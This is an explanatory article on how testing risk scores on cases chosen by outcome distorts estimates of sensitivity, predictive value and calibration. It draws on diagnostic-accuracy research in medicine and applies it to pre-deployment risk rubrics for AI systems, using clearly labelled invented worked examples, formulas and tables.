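# Spectrum and selection bias when risk scores are tested on cases chosen by outcome

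## What a risk score is and how it is tested

A risk score is a number or grade, computed before anyone knows the outcome, that ranks cases by how likely the outcome is. QRISK2, one of many in medicine, estimates a patient's ten-year risk of developing cardiovascular disease from facts about the patient. An AI risk rubric is the same kind of tool for an AI system. Before deployment, assessors rate the system on criteria such as how many people it will reach, whether it can act without a person's approval, and how hard its mistakes would be to undo. They combine the ratings into a total or a tier, which leads to a decision to release the system, release it with conditions, review it further, or not release it.

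The easiest way to test a risk score is to apply it to cases where the harm has already happened. An investigator takes people who have had a heart attack, or AI systems that have caused an incident, works out what their scores would have been beforehand, and counts how many fall in the high-risk group. The result shows how many of these cases the score would have caught. Someone who sees a high score for a new patient or system needs to know how likely the harm is in that case. A good test result tells them much less about this than one might expect, as a small invented example shows.

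### The measures, on one example

Suppose 10,000 AI deployments launch in some period and 100 of them later cause a serious incident. Those 100 are the cases and the other 9,900 are the non-cases. The base rate, the share of the population at risk that has the outcome in the period, is 1%. Before launch, assessors rated every deployment with Rubric A and marked it as high risk if its total was at or above a threshold they had already fixed. Rubric A flags 80 of the 100 cases and 990 of the 9,900 non-cases.

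Sensitivity is the share of cases that the score had marked as high risk, here 80%. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it had left unmarked, here 8,910 of 9,900, or 90%; the remaining 10% is the false-positive rate. Calculating either one means starting from the outcome and looking back at the score. The flag rate is the share of the whole population that the score marks, here 1,070 of 10,000, or 10.7%. Positive predictive value is the share of deployments flagged by Rubric A that went on to have an incident, here 80 of 1,070, or 7.5%. It starts from the score and looks ahead to the outcome, which is the direction the user cares about.

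That figure can look like a mistake next to 80% and 90%. It isn't one. Non-cases outnumber cases by 99 to 1, so a tenth of the non-cases swamps four fifths of the cases. The same step in odds runs through the likelihood ratio, which Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, define for a positive result as sensitivity divided by the false-positive rate. Multiplying the odds before the test by this ratio gives the odds after it:

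$$\frac{1}{99}\times\frac{0.80}{0.10}=\frac{8}{99}$$

Odds of 8 to 99 are a probability of 8/107, which is 7.5% again. A flag therefore raises the estimated risk from 1% to 7.5%, and the absence of a flag lowers it to about 0.2% (20 of 8,930). Whether 7.5% is enough to hold back a launch depends on how the harm from an incident compares with the harm from a delay, which accuracy measures don't include.

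All these figures except the base rate depend on the threshold. If the assessors lower it, they catch more cases but also flag more harmless deployments. The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not require choosing a threshold, since it is the probability that a randomly drawn case scores higher than a randomly drawn non-case. A value of 1 means perfect ranking and 0.5 means ranking no better than chance. If we know only whether Rubric A flagged each deployment, many pairs tie, and a tie usually counts as half. The AUC is then 0.72 for the pairs in the right order plus half of 0.26 for the ties, or 0.85.

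The AUC depends only on order, so it cannot show whether the stated risks are the right size. Calibration, the agreement between predicted risks and the frequencies later observed, has to be checked separately. In *External validation of clinical prediction models using big datasets from e-health records*, Riley, Ensor and colleagues (2016) explain that of 100 people to whom a perfectly calibrated model gives a risk of r%, r will have the outcome. Suppose the makers of Rubric A had said that a flag means a 30% chance of an incident. They would have expected 321 incidents among the 1,070 flagged deployments, but there were 80. The AUC would still be 0.85, but the risk attached to a flag would be four times too high. (A rubric that outputs only "high" or "tier 3" has no calibration to check until someone attaches a probability to the tier.) Riley and colleagues cite a review of 78 medical studies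 that tested prediction models on new data, 68% of which did not report evaluating calibration.

### Three ways to run the test

The 10,000 deployments above form a cohort, a group that investigators enrol before anyone knows the outcome and then follow, so that cases and non-cases come from the same source. Investigators can estimate every quantity defined so far from a cohort, but doing so takes a lot of work when incidents are rare. At a base rate of 1%, they have to score and follow 10,000 deployments to see 100 incidents.

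In a case-control validation, the investigator recruits cases and non-cases separately, by known outcome, perhaps taking all 100 cases and a sample of 100 non-cases. This is far cheaper. Researchers commonly treat sensitivity, specificity and AUC as independent of the base rate, and *A novel method for interrogating receiver operating characteristic curves* points out that this belief makes it easier to justify case-control studies of new prognostic markers. If the 100 non-cases are a fair sample, Rubric A will flag about 80 of the cases and 10 of the non-cases, which gives the right sensitivity and specificity. But 80 of the 90 flags, or 89%, will then be correct, and that figure is an artefact of recruiting one non-case per case. UCSF's *Critical appraisal of studies of diagnostic test accuracy*, a textbook chapter, states that separate sampling gives no information about the probability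 of disease before or after the test. Anyone who wants the positive predictive value needs a base rate from another source.

A cases-only audit excludes non-cases, so sensitivity is the only listed measure it can estimate. A rubric that flagged every deployment would have 100% sensitivity in such an audit.

| Quantity | Rubric A | Cohort | Case-control validation | Cases-only audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
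| Sensitivity | 80% | Yes | If the cases are typical | If the cases are typical |
| Specificity | 90% | Yes | If the non-cases are typical | No |
| AUC | 0.85 | Yes | If both groups are typical | No |
| Base rate | 1% | Yes | No | No |
| Flag rate | 10.7% | Yes | Only with an outside base rate | No |
| Positive predictive value | 7.5% | Yes | Only with an outside base rate | No |
| Calibration | Depends on the risks stated | Yes | Only with an outside base rate | No |

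### When the cases are not typical

That table depends heavily on the condition "if the cases are typical", which medical researchers learned to distrust after promising tests failed. In *Problems of spectrum and bias in evaluating the efficacy of diagnostic tests*, Ransohoff and Feinstein (1978) asked why so many diagnostic tests had been met with optimism and then proved worthless. They reviewed a series of investigations and found two recurring faults. Investigators had chosen too narrow a range of patients, among the diseased, the non-diseased or both, which could make sensitivity and specificity falsely high. Investigators had also let knowledge of the diagnosis influence how they read the test, or let the test result influence the diagnosis.

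One of their two examples was carcinoembryonic antigen, a substance measured in blood. Jaeschke, Guyatt and Sackett report the promising early results in *Users' Guides to the Medical Literature*. Of 36 people with known advanced cancer of the colon or rectum, 35 had elevated levels, a sensitivity of 97%, while levels in normal people were much lower. The test was far less accurate when other investigators tried it on patients with earlier cancers, and on patients with other cancers and gut disorders that a doctor might confuse with colorectal cancer. Doctors stopped using it for diagnosis and screening and kept it only for monitoring patients already known to have cancer. "Almost any test can distinguish the healthy from the severely affected", Jaeschke and colleagues write, and this ability has no bearing on whether a test is useful.

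At the other end of the spectrum, Stevens, Mackay and Cullen (1975), in *Carcinoembryonic antigen in an unselected elderly population*, tested stored blood collected from 956 people aged 60 or over in a 1969 health survey of one Western Australian district. They then reviewed four years of health records without knowing the test results. Of the 44 people who had tested positive, six developed a cancer of a kind that often raises the antigen, as did 18 of the 912 who had tested negative. The test was therefore positive in 6 of the 24 people who developed such cancers, a sensitivity of 25%.

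The drop from 97% to 25% cannot be attributed entirely to choosing sicker patients. Stevens and colleagues also used a different assay and counted cancers of the lung, breast, stomach, liver and pancreas along with those of the colon, and some of the tumours may not have existed when the survey team drew the blood. The drop could also be larger, because doctors had already suspected three of the six detected cancers before 1969; without those, the test found 3 of 21. The antigen was still of some use, since cancer was about seven times as common among the positives as among the negatives. Fifteen of the 44 positives were heavy smokers, a source of false alarms that a comparison group of healthy non-smokers would have hidden.

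Spectrum bias is the error that arises when the mix of cases or non-cases in a study differs from the mix on which the score will be used. Usher-Smith and colleagues explain the mechanism with a simulation. Each person has a true value of some trait, such as blood glucose, and has the disease if that value is above a cut-off. The test measures the trait with some error. This error rarely puts people far from the cut-off on the wrong side, so accuracy depends on how many people in the sample are close to it. With 20% of the sample diseased and the trait spread in a single bell curve, the simulated test had a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 95%. These figures rose to 98% and 99% when the share of diseased people stayed the same but the trait was drawn from two separate humps, as might happen if a study took its cases from a hospital and its controls from the community.

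This matters for the entries in the table that read "only with an outside base rate". Usher-Smith and colleagues imagine a doctor who reads two reports on one test for bacterial infection. The first compared 40 infected patients from an ear, nose and throat clinic with 60 controls from an orthopaedic clinic, and found that sensitivity and specificity were both 97%. The second, in the general population, found a sensitivity of 72% and a specificity of 92%. Using the correct base rate for his patients, 10%, the doctor calculates that a positive result means a 78% chance of infection from the first report and a 50% chance from the second. The correct base rate removes only part of the error, because the sensitivity and specificity used in the calculation are also wrong for his patients.

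The error can also make a test look worse. Elie and Coste (2008), in *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases*, analysed cervical smears from 1,781 women, some attending routine screening and others referred to a clinic after an abnormal smear. Sensitivity was 93% and specificity 60% in the clinic, compared with 70% and 94% in screening. About 5% of the screened women had lesions. Applying the clinic's figures to them would put the chance of a lesion after a positive smear at 12%, whereas the screening figures put it at about 40%. Nearly all the healthy women in the clinic had already had an abnormal smear and were hard to classify, so the test looked worse at identifying healthy women than it is in ordinary use.

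Some researchers object to calling this "bias". The phrase "spectrum bias" grew out of a discussion by Ransohoff and Feinstein, who, as Usher-Smith and colleagues note, did not use it themselves. Usher-Smith and colleagues prefer "spectrum effect", because variation between groups of patients is inherent in tests. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* adds that an estimate from a narrow group is valid for that group. Elie and Coste keep both terms, using "effect" where sensitivity or specificity differs between groups and "bias" where the likelihood ratio differs as well, so that the probability after the test changes. They concede that "bias" may mislead, since it normally implies a badly designed study. The objection seems right about the variation itself. But an investigator who tests a rubric on famous failures means to apply the result to new systems, and an error in applying it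 should be called bias.

Selection bias is a related error that arises when a case's entry into the study depends on the outcome, the score or something tied to both. It would affect a test of Rubric A if only 50 of the 100 incidents in the earlier example ever became public. Reporters watch widely used systems most closely, and wide use also adds points on the rubric, so 48 of the 80 flagged incidents might reach the news but only 2 of the 20 unflagged ones. An auditor who worked from the news would find that Rubric A caught 48 of 50 incidents, or 96%, although its sensitivity is 80%. Here selection has produced the wrong spectrum of cases, and the two biases often occur together in this way. Spectrum bias can also occur without selection bias. A cohort of hospital patients with no such filter within it still has the wrong spectrum for testing a score that will be used in a village surgery.

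Reviewers of medical tests now look for both. The *Quality Assessment of Diagnostic Accuracy Studies-2 (QUADAS-2) checklist*, a standard form for judging such studies, includes a question about whether the investigators avoided a case-control design. Investigators often use one. *Potential of Fecal Carcinoembryonic Antigen for Noninvasive Detection of Colorectal Cancer*, a systematic review of the same antigen measured in stool, found only case-control studies of people already diagnosed, and rated all of them at high risk of bias in the choice of patients.

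### From diagnosis to prognosis

Nearly all of this evidence concerns diagnosis, where the condition is either present or absent at the time of the test. A rubric for AI systems is a prognostic tool. *Transparent reporting of a multivariable prediction model for individual prognosis or diagnosis*, a reporting guideline for medical prediction studies, describes prognosis as predicting whether an event will occur within a certain period, with a longitudinal relation between score and outcome. It is unclear how far the lessons from diagnosis apply to prognosis.

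Comparing extremes is surely a danger when testing risk rubrics too. If an investigator compares notorious disasters with toy projects, almost any rubric will separate them. But a sample of severe incidents will not necessarily inflate a rubric's sensitivity the way a sample of advanced cancers inflated the antigen test's. The antigen test detected a disease that was already present, and more advanced disease produced a stronger signal in the blood. An incident that has not happened yet produces no such signal, and the worst failure of the year may come from a system that looked unremarkable at launch.

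A perfect diagnostic test would have a sensitivity and specificity of 100%, but even a perfect prognostic score would not, because two deployments can carry the same risk and, by chance, only one goes wrong. If each of the 1,070 deployments that Rubric A flagged truly had a 7.5% risk, then a flag meaning "7.5%" was correct for all of them, including the 990 counted as false positives. Usher-Smith and colleagues extend their simulation to risk scores by treating "true ten-year risk above 10%" as the condition to detect, but investigators can observe only who had the event, not anyone's true risk.

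Time also passes between the score and the outcome, during which operators can withdraw or repair the system and investigators can lose track of it. Lee, Mulder and colleagues, in *Development of the Quality Assessment of Prognostic Accuracy Studies (QUAPAS) Tool*, adapted the QUADAS-2 checklist to prognosis because reviewers had no comparable tool and were using the diagnostic version. They added a question about flow and timing and a new section on statistical analysis. Even within medicine, Wolff, Moons and colleagues acknowledge in *PROBAST*, a tool for judging studies of prediction models, "limited empirical evidence" on which sources of bias matter most. An inflation factor measured on diagnostic tests is therefore a reason to expect inflated results when an AI rubric is tested on known failures, but a poor basis for calculating how inflated they will be.

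## What can be calculated from cases alone, and from cases with controls

Suppose a second team had rated the same 10,000 deployments with Rubric B, which flags 80 of the 100 cases and 7,920 of the 9,900 non-cases. Its sensitivity is 80%, the same as Rubric A's, so an auditor who looked only at the 100 incidents could not tell the two rubrics apart. But only 80 of the 8,000 deployments that Rubric B flagged, or 1%, later had an incident. This equals the base rate, so Rubric B did no better than flagging 80% of deployments at random.

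Sensitivity and positive predictive value describe the same 80 flagged cases as shares of different totals. Among all 10,000 deployments, the share that are flagged cases equals the base rate times the sensitivity. It also equals the flag rate times the positive predictive value. Setting the two products equal and dividing by the flag rate gives

$$\text{positive predictive value}=\frac{\text{sensitivity}\times\text{base rate}}{\text{flag rate}}$$

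For Rubric A this is 0.80 × 0.01 / 0.107, or 7.5%, and for Rubric B it is 0.80 × 0.01 / 0.80, or 1%. A cases-only audit gives only the sensitivity, and knowing the base rate as well would not help much. If a rubric catches 80 of the 100 incidents, the risk for a flagged deployment could be anywhere from 0.8%, slightly below average, if the rubric also flagged all 9,900 harmless deployments, to 100%, if it flagged none of them.

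Not knowing the flag rate limits the audit more than not knowing the base rate. Dividing both sides of the identity by the base rate shows that a flag multiplies the average risk by sensitivity over flag rate, which is about 7.5 for Rubric A and exactly 1 for Rubric B. An auditor with only incidents can therefore estimate this ratio by scoring a random sample of deployments, without waiting for outcomes. In *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, King and Zeng (2001) describe the controls in a similarly designed study of international conflict as "contaminated", because the comparison group came from the whole population and could include some cases. At a base rate of 1%, this contamination has little effect. If two rubrics flag the same share of deployments, cases alone are enough to rank them, because the one with the higher sensitivity must also have the higher predictive value.

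### A calibrated score that misses most cases

Low sensitivity can mislead just as badly. For example, a score could give everyone in a population exactly the right risk of some disease, which is 2% for 90% of people and 10% for the rest. Of 10,000 people, 180 of the 9,000 at low risk would fall ill, as would 100 of the 1,000 at higher risk. The low-risk group would therefore produce 180 of the 280 cases, or 64%.

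Every risk the score states is correct, and people in the high-risk group are five times as likely to fall ill as the rest. But the low-risk group has nine times as many people, so nearly two thirds of the 280 patients come from it. An auditor who began with those patients would report that the score had missed nearly two thirds of them, and might well recommend scrapping it.

The general formula follows the same steps. Let f(r) describe how risk is spread over the population, so that a share f(r) dr of people have a risk close to r. If the score is perfectly calibrated, a fraction r of them fall ill, which makes r f(r) dr the share of the population who have that risk and become cases. Adding these shares up above the threshold t, and dividing by the total, gives the sensitivity:

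$$\text{sensitivity}(t)=\frac{\int_t^1 r\,f(r)\,dr}{\int_0^1 r\,f(r)\,dr}$$

The denominator is the mean risk, which for a calibrated score is also the base rate.

How many cases a perfect score catches therefore depends on how widely the risks are spread. Suppose the risk of an incident averages 1% across AI deployments and is exponentially distributed, so that most deployments have low risk and a few have much higher risk. Flagging every deployment with a risk above 2% would mark 13.5% of them and catch 41% of incidents. Catching 80% would require a threshold of about 0.8%, which would flag 44% of deployments. These figures assume that each deployment's risk is known exactly, so no rubric could do better in this population. Rubric A catches 80% with a flag rate of 10.7%, which is possible only if a small minority of deployments carries most of the risk.

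An auditor of known cases who knows how many people are in each tier, and what risk the score's makers assigned to it, can also use the formula to calculate that 64% of cases should come from the low tier. Finding 64% would support the score, and finding 85% would count against it. This checks only the ratio between the two stated risks, because doubling both would leave the 64% unchanged.

Polygenic risk scores, which add up many small genetic differences into one number, show the pattern in real diseases. Hingorani, Gratton and colleagues (2023), in *Performance of polygenic risk scores in screening, prediction, and risk stratification*, worked out from published figures how 926 such scores perform across 310 diseases. With the threshold set to flag 5% of the people who stay healthy, the median share of future patients caught was 11%. For breast cancer, a 50-year-old woman in the top 2.5%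 of scores has ten-year odds of 1 to 19, compared with 1 to 41 for women of her age in general, yet that top group contributes only 6% of cases. (Audits of heart attack patients turn up the same thing for cardiovascular scores.)

Hingorani and colleagues conclude that polygenic scores perform poorly. That seems right for population screening, since a programme using them would miss nine in ten future patients. But the miss rate is not evidence that the odds of 1 to 19 are wrong. Hingorani and colleagues also judge the scores poor at predicting an individual's risk. The relevant evidence for that judgement is how little the odds differ between people, which cannot be measured from cases alone.

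### What known failures can refute

Political scientists call the cases-only design selection on the dependent variable. An example is studying only revolutions to explain why revolutions happen. The usual advice is to avoid this design, although comparative case studies often rely on it, as Dion (2011) observes in *Evidência e Inferência em Estudos Comparados*, the Portuguese translation of a 1998 article. The advice has an exception for necessary conditions, which are claims of the form "no revolution without X". *Paired comparison and theory development considerations for case selection* treats this exception as a major qualification to the rule and holds that a researcher testing such a claim often should select on the outcome. Only a revolution without X can contradict the claim, so countries that had no revolution don't bear on it, whether they had X or not.

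Cases alone can refute the claim that every failure scores high. The claim amounts to a sensitivity of 100%, so a single incident in an unflagged deployment disproves it, provided the assessors scored that deployment correctly. An auditor of Rubric A would find 20 such incidents. If a developer exempted unflagged systems from review on the grounds that they cannot cause serious harm, those 20 incidents would be enough to refute that reason.

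The 20 incidents do not show that the exemption is unwise. Unflagged deployments had incidents at a rate of 0.2%, which might be low enough to justify skipping the review, and calculating that rate requires non-cases. The incidents also don't count against a score that gave its lowest tier a small risk, because any risk above zero implies some failures over enough deployments. Trusting a calibrated score therefore doesn't justify claiming that every failure scores high.

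If a rubric flags every failure in an audit, that proves much less than a single missed failure would, because a rubric that flags every system would also miss none, just as oxygen is trivially a necessary condition for war. An audit of failures can't test the converse claim, that every system with a high score fails, because the counterexamples would be flagged systems that did no harm, which the audit leaves out.

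A record without misses is even weaker evidence when it covers few incidents. Suppose an auditor draws 20 incidents at random and the rubric had flagged all of them. If the true sensitivity were p, the chance of this result would be p²⁰, which falls to 5% when p is 0.86. The one-sided 95% lower bound on sensitivity is therefore 86%, and the rubric could still be missing about one incident in seven. It would take 59 incidents without a miss to raise the bound to 95%, and 299 to raise it to 99%. One miss among the 20 would lower it to 78%. These figures assume independent draws, so 20 incidents involving the same three AI models would provide less evidence than 20 unrelated ones.

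### Adding non-cases

A case-control validation can estimate sensitivity, specificity and AUC correctly, even though the investigator chooses people or systems by their outcome. Sensitivity is the proportion of cases that the score flags. A random sample of cases gives the right value, apart from sampling error, however many controls (non-cases recruited for comparison) the study includes. Likewise, a random sample of non-cases gives the right specificity, however many cases the study includes. The AUC compares the scores of cases and non-cases in pairs. A study with 100 cases and 100 controls contains 10,000 such pairs, drawn from the same two groups as the pairs in the full population.

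Biesheuvel, Vergouwe and colleagues (2008), in *Advantages of the nested case-control design in diagnostic research*, tested whether samples of cases and controls give similar accuracy estimates to the full cohort they are drawn from. They used data on 1,295 patients whose doctors suspected a blood clot in a deep vein of the leg. Every patient had an ultrasound scan, which found a clot in 289. The researchers kept all 289 cases and drew controls at random from the other 1,006, at ratios from one to four controls per case, repeating the draw 100 times for each ratio. In the full cohort, a blood test called D-dimer had a sensitivity of 94% and a specificity of 38%, and the difference in size between the patient's calves had an AUC of 0.69. The average estimates from the samples were very similar.

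Sampling by outcome changes the proportion of cases, which distorts every measure that depends on it. In a one-to-one sample from this cohort, the D-dimer result was abnormal in 271 cases and about 178 controls. In that sample, 60% of abnormal results were correct, double the 30% in the full cohort. Biesheuvel and colleagues recovered the 30% by counting each control as the 3.48 patients it represented, which they could do only because they knew the size of the cohort.

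For Rubric A, the apparent predictive value with m controls per case is 0.80 / (0.80 + 0.10m). This is 89% with one control per case and 67% with four. It reaches the true value of 7.5% only with 99 controls per case, the ratio in the population.

Choosing cases by outcome distorts calibration even more visibly. In *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models*, Rentroia-Pacheco, Bellomo and colleagues (2024) tested BOADICEA, a model that predicts breast cancer, on 4,377 women in Rotterdam, of whom 163 developed the disease within ten years. The full cohort had 1.69 times as many cancers as the model predicted. In samples of 163 cases and 163 controls, the unadjusted ratio of observed to predicted cancers was 18.38. An investigator who didn't adjust for the sampling would conclude that BOADICEA understates risk eighteenfold, but most of that gap came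 from leaving out about 4,000 healthy women.

The concordance index, a relative of the AUC for outcomes that arrive over time, also fell in these samples, from 0.65 to 0.61. This drop does not necessarily contradict the claim that ranking survives. Rentroia-Pacheco and colleagues chose each control from the women still free of cancer when a given case fell ill, which favours women with long follow-up more than simple random sampling would. The index also counts pairs in which both women are cases, and the model ranks such a pair correctly if the woman who fell ill sooner had the higher predicted risk. By a rough count, these pairs rise from about 2% of the total in the cohort to about a third in the samples, which probably explains part of the drop.

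### Correcting a logistic model

Many risk scores come from logistic regression, which models the logarithm of the odds of the outcome as a constant, the intercept, plus a weighted sum of the predictors:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=\beta_0+\beta_1x_1+\dots+\beta_kx_k$$

Logistic models can be corrected exactly for sampling by outcome. Keeping all 100 cases and 100 of the 9,900 non-cases multiplies the odds of being a case by 99 for every kind of deployment, regardless of its predictors. This adds ln 99 to the model's intercept and leaves the weights on the predictors unchanged. Prentice and Pyke (1979), in *Logistic Disease Incidence Models and Case-Control Studies*, showed that investigators can fit the model to case-control data as if they had followed people forward in time and still get valid odds ratios and standard errors.

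Only the intercept then needs correcting. King and Zeng, who call the step prior correction, subtract from it

$$\ln\left[\left(\frac{1-\tau}{\tau}\right)\left(\frac{\bar y}{1-\bar y}\right)\right]$$

where τ is the base rate in the population and ȳ is the share of cases in the sample. With a base rate of 1% and equal numbers of cases and controls, this is ln 99, or about 4.60.

A logistic model with Rubric A's flag as its only predictor, fitted to the 100 cases and 100 controls, gives log odds of ln(80/10) = 2.08 for a flagged deployment and ln(20/90) = −1.50 for an unflagged one. Subtracting 4.60 gives −2.52 and −6.10, which are probabilities of 7.5% and 0.2%, the same as in the full cohort. The correction does not change the odds ratio between flagged and unflagged deployments, which is 36.

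The corrected risk depends heavily on the base rate used. If the base rate were 0.1% instead of 1%, a flag from Rubric A would mean a risk of 0.8%, and if it were 5%, a risk of 30%. King and Zeng work mainly on wars, where the base rate is easy to find because lists of wars exist and anyone can count pairs of countries. Their data contain 303,814 yearly observations of such pairs, 1,042 of them at war. For studies with no such count, they point to methods that take a range of possible base rates and return a range of estimates.

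A small control group makes the false-positive rate uncertain. If Rubric A flags 10 of 100 controls, the 95% interval for that rate runs from about 5% to 18%. Even with the sensitivity and base rate known exactly, the predictive value could be anywhere from 4% to 14%. If it flags 50 of 500 controls, that range narrows to between 6% and 10%. When cases are scarce, King and Zeng advise collecting all or most of them, but seldom more than about two to five non-cases per case, because each further non-case adds less information. Their advice is about estimating the weights on the predictors. An investigator who mainly wants the predictive value of a flag for a rare harm may have reason to collect more non-cases, since that value depends mostly on the false-positive rate.

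### Where the cases and controls come from

The correction works only if the investigator sampled each group at random from its own population or included that whole population. *The clinical meaning of the area under a receiver operating characteristic curve* states the same condition for its finding that a marker's best achievable accuracy, as derived from the AUC, does not depend on the share of cases in the sample.

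King and Zeng illustrate how this goes wrong with a study that compares every liver cancer patient at a local hospital with a random sample of Americans without liver cancer. Besides having the disease, the patients differ from the controls in being inclined to seek care, having found the right specialist and having had the right tests. Any predictor connected with those other differences will seem to predict cancer. One remedy is to choose controls who had the same test and turned out to be healthy, though the results then apply only to health-conscious people with similar symptoms. An auditor who takes AI incidents from newspapers and controls from a company's list of products would have the same problem, because a rubric's scores could differ between the two groups simply by reflecting which systems journalists write about.

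A sample from a single source can still have the wrong mix of cases. Sensitivity is an average over the kinds of case in the sample:

$$\text{sensitivity}=\sum_k w_k s_k$$

Here w_k is the share of cases of kind k and s_k is the sensitivity among them. Suppose a rubric catches 95% of severe incidents and 50% of mild ones. This could happen if the rubric gives points for having many users, and having many users also makes incidents worse. In a sample with 80% severe and 20% mild incidents, its sensitivity is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 50%, or 86%. In a sample with 20% severe and 80% mild incidents, the same rubric has a sensitivity of 59%.

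Anyone who records severity can report the 95% and the 50% separately, and readers can then reweight them for the mix of severities they expect. This requires enough cases of each severity, and the incidents within each group have to be typical. It fails if nobody reports mild incidents, because reweighting can't restore a group that is absent from the data.

Specificity is likewise an average over kinds of non-case, and the likelihood ratio depends on both sensitivity and specificity. Usher-Smith and colleagues cite an exercise test for coronary artery disease whose positive likelihood ratio was 3.8 in patients with a systolic blood pressure above 140 and 17.0 in patients with lower pressure. A positive result would raise a 10% chance of disease to 30% in the first group and 65% in the second. It is less clear how often such differences arise, but they also cite a review of 23 meta-analyses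 of diagnostic accuracy, which found a statistically significant association between prevalence and sensitivity or specificity in about one in three. Applying the same sensitivity and specificity to a population with a different base rate is therefore often a reasonable approximation, but it needs checking.

### Matching controls to cases

Investigators sometimes match controls to cases, choosing for each case a non-case who is similar in age, sex or another risk factor. This deliberately makes the controls unrepresentative of non-cases in general. Matching helps keep that factor from distorting the comparison in research on causes, but in a test of a risk score it can remove the differences the score relies on.

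As an extreme example, suppose Rubric A has a single criterion and flags a deployment if it reaches more than a million people. If 80% of cases and 10% of non-cases have that reach, the AUC is 0.85. Suppose an investigator then pairs each case with a harmless deployment of similar reach. Now 80% of the controls also reach more than a million people, so Rubric A flags both groups equally often and its AUC drops to 0.50, no better than chance.

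Real scores combine several factors, so matching on one of them usually removes only part of the AUC. In *Matching in studies of classification accuracy*, Janes and Pepe (2008) find that measures of accuracy can be biased when the analysis ignores the matching, and they consider it essential to adjust for the matched factors. In *A concordance index for matched case-control studies with applications in cancer risk*, Brentnall, Cuzick and colleagues argue that an AUC from a matched study analysed as if it were unmatched does not describe the population of interest. They propose an index that measures ranking conditional on the matched factors. For Rubric A, such an index would describe how well the rubric ranks deployments of similar reach. This is useful to know, but it differs from the AUC among all deployments, so a comparison of rubrics should not set one measure against the other.

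Matching causes even more trouble when estimating how much a new marker adds to risk factors that doctors already use. In *Biases introduced by choosing controls to match risk factors of cases*, Fan, Feng and colleagues (2012) used simulated data and data on critically ill patients to compare true performance with estimates from matched and unmatched studies. Matching made the new marker look worse on its own and overstated what it added to the known factors two- to tenfold. A likely reason is that matched cases and controls barely differ on the known factors, so the new marker accounts for nearly all the remaining discrimination. In some of their examples, matching even ranked the worse of two markers higher.

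Matched studies can also understate added value. Rentroia-Pacheco and colleagues found that the genetic part of BOADICEA raised the concordance index by 10 percentage points in the full cohort, but the unadjusted gain was 4 points in samples matched on non-genetic risk and 7 in unmatched samples. Because the error can go in either direction, readers cannot correct a matched study's results by applying a standard discount.

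Janes and Pepe still see a case for matching, because in many settings it is the most efficient way to choose controls by their characteristics. Correcting for its effects requires information from outside the matched sample. Fan and colleagues require data on the matched risk factors in the whole population, and Huang (2016), in *Evaluating and comparing biomarkers*, studies a method that weights each person by the inverse of their chance of selection. An auditor who pairs each failed AI system with a similar one that did no harm should therefore record which traits the pairs share and how common those traits are among all deployments. Without this information, nobody can use the study's AUC to estimate the rubric's AUC in use.

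## Case-control validations compared with studies of unselected people

Case-control validation gives the right sensitivity and specificity if the cases and controls are typical, but investigators can rarely check whether they are. Researchers have estimated the size of the error by comparing published case-control studies with other studies of the same medical test. In the other studies, investigators enrolled people who came to a clinic with certain symptoms, tested them all and then established who had the disease. If tests regularly look better in the case-control studies, that design probably inflates estimates of accuracy.

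### How large the difference is

These comparisons usually express accuracy as a diagnostic odds ratio, which combines sensitivity and specificity in one number:

$$\text{diagnostic odds ratio}=\frac{\text{sensitivity}}{1-\text{sensitivity}}\times\frac{\text{specificity}}{1-\text{specificity}}$$

The odds ratio is 4 × 9, or 36, for Rubric A and 1 for a useless test. To measure the effect of a design, researchers divide the odds ratio from studies that used the design by the odds ratio from studies that tested the same test without it. A result of 3 means that the odds ratio was three times as high in the studies that used the design.

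In 1999 Lijmer and colleagues made this comparison across 184 studies of 218 tests. The odds ratio was 3.0 times as high (95% interval 2.0 to 4.5) in studies that used a diseased group and a separate control group as in studies of a clinical population. This was the largest effect they reported. The next largest, a 2.2-fold increase, came from using different reference tests to confirm positive and negative results.

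Rutjes, Reitsma and colleagues (2006), in *Evidence of bias and variation in diagnostic accuracy studies*, repeated the analysis on 487 studies from 31 meta-analyses, none of which Lijmer and colleagues had used. They also separated case-control studies of severe cases and healthy controls from all other case-control designs. The first group had odds ratios 4.9 times as high as studies of clinical cohorts (interval 0.6 to 37.3), and the second group had odds ratios 1.1 times as high (interval 0.4 to 3.4).

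The figure of 4.9 is weak evidence by itself. It rests on five studies from two meta-analyses. The overestimate was severe in the one on a laboratory test for gram-negative bacterial infection and much smaller in the one on CAGE, a questionnaire that screens for alcohol abuse. The intervals for the two kinds of case-control study also overlap so much that chance could explain the gap between 4.9 and 1.1.

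Lijmer and colleagues got a narrower interval partly because they assumed that a design flaw has the same effect on every test. Rutjes and colleagues let the effect vary between meta-analyses, which seems more realistic, and they attribute their wider intervals to this choice. They estimated the variance of the case-control effect at 0.7 on the logarithmic scale. This is a standard deviation of 0.84, so the effect for a typical test would differ from the average by a factor of about 2.3 in either direction. Even if the average inflation were known to be threefold, the inflation for a particular test could easily be negligible or sevenfold.

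Their results also give reason for caution about the smaller effects. Studies that enrolled patients non-consecutively had odds ratios 1.5 times as high as studies that enrolled every eligible patient in turn. But studies that enrolled a random sample of eligible patients had odds ratios 1.7 times as high (interval 0.9 to 3.2), even though random sampling should not bias a study. This could be chance, since only 17 studies sampled at random, or the studies may have differed in ways the analysis did not capture. Only one of the 487 studies met every design standard, so nearly all the comparisons were between flawed studies.

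### What a threefold error means

Suppose a case-control validation had produced Rubric A's sensitivity of 80% and specificity of 90%, and that the resulting odds ratio of 36 was three times the true value of 12. Many pairs of sensitivity and specificity give an odds ratio of 12. If 1% of deployments have an incident, the probability that a flagged deployment has one differs a good deal among those pairs.

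| Where the error lies | True sensitivity | True specificity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| No error | 80% | 90% | 7.5% |
| All in sensitivity | 57% | 90% | 5.5% |
| Split equally on the odds scale | 70% | 84% | 4.2% |
| All in specificity | 80% | 75% | 3.1% |

The same threefold error can therefore reduce the predictive value by about a quarter or by more than half. The reduction is larger when the error is in specificity, because non-cases far outnumber cases. *A systematic review classifies sources of bias and variation in diagnostic test accuracy studies* found consistent evidence that case-control designs have an effect, and that effects were generally stronger for sensitivity than for specificity. The second finding would favour the milder rows of the table, although it covers many sources of bias, not only case-control designs.

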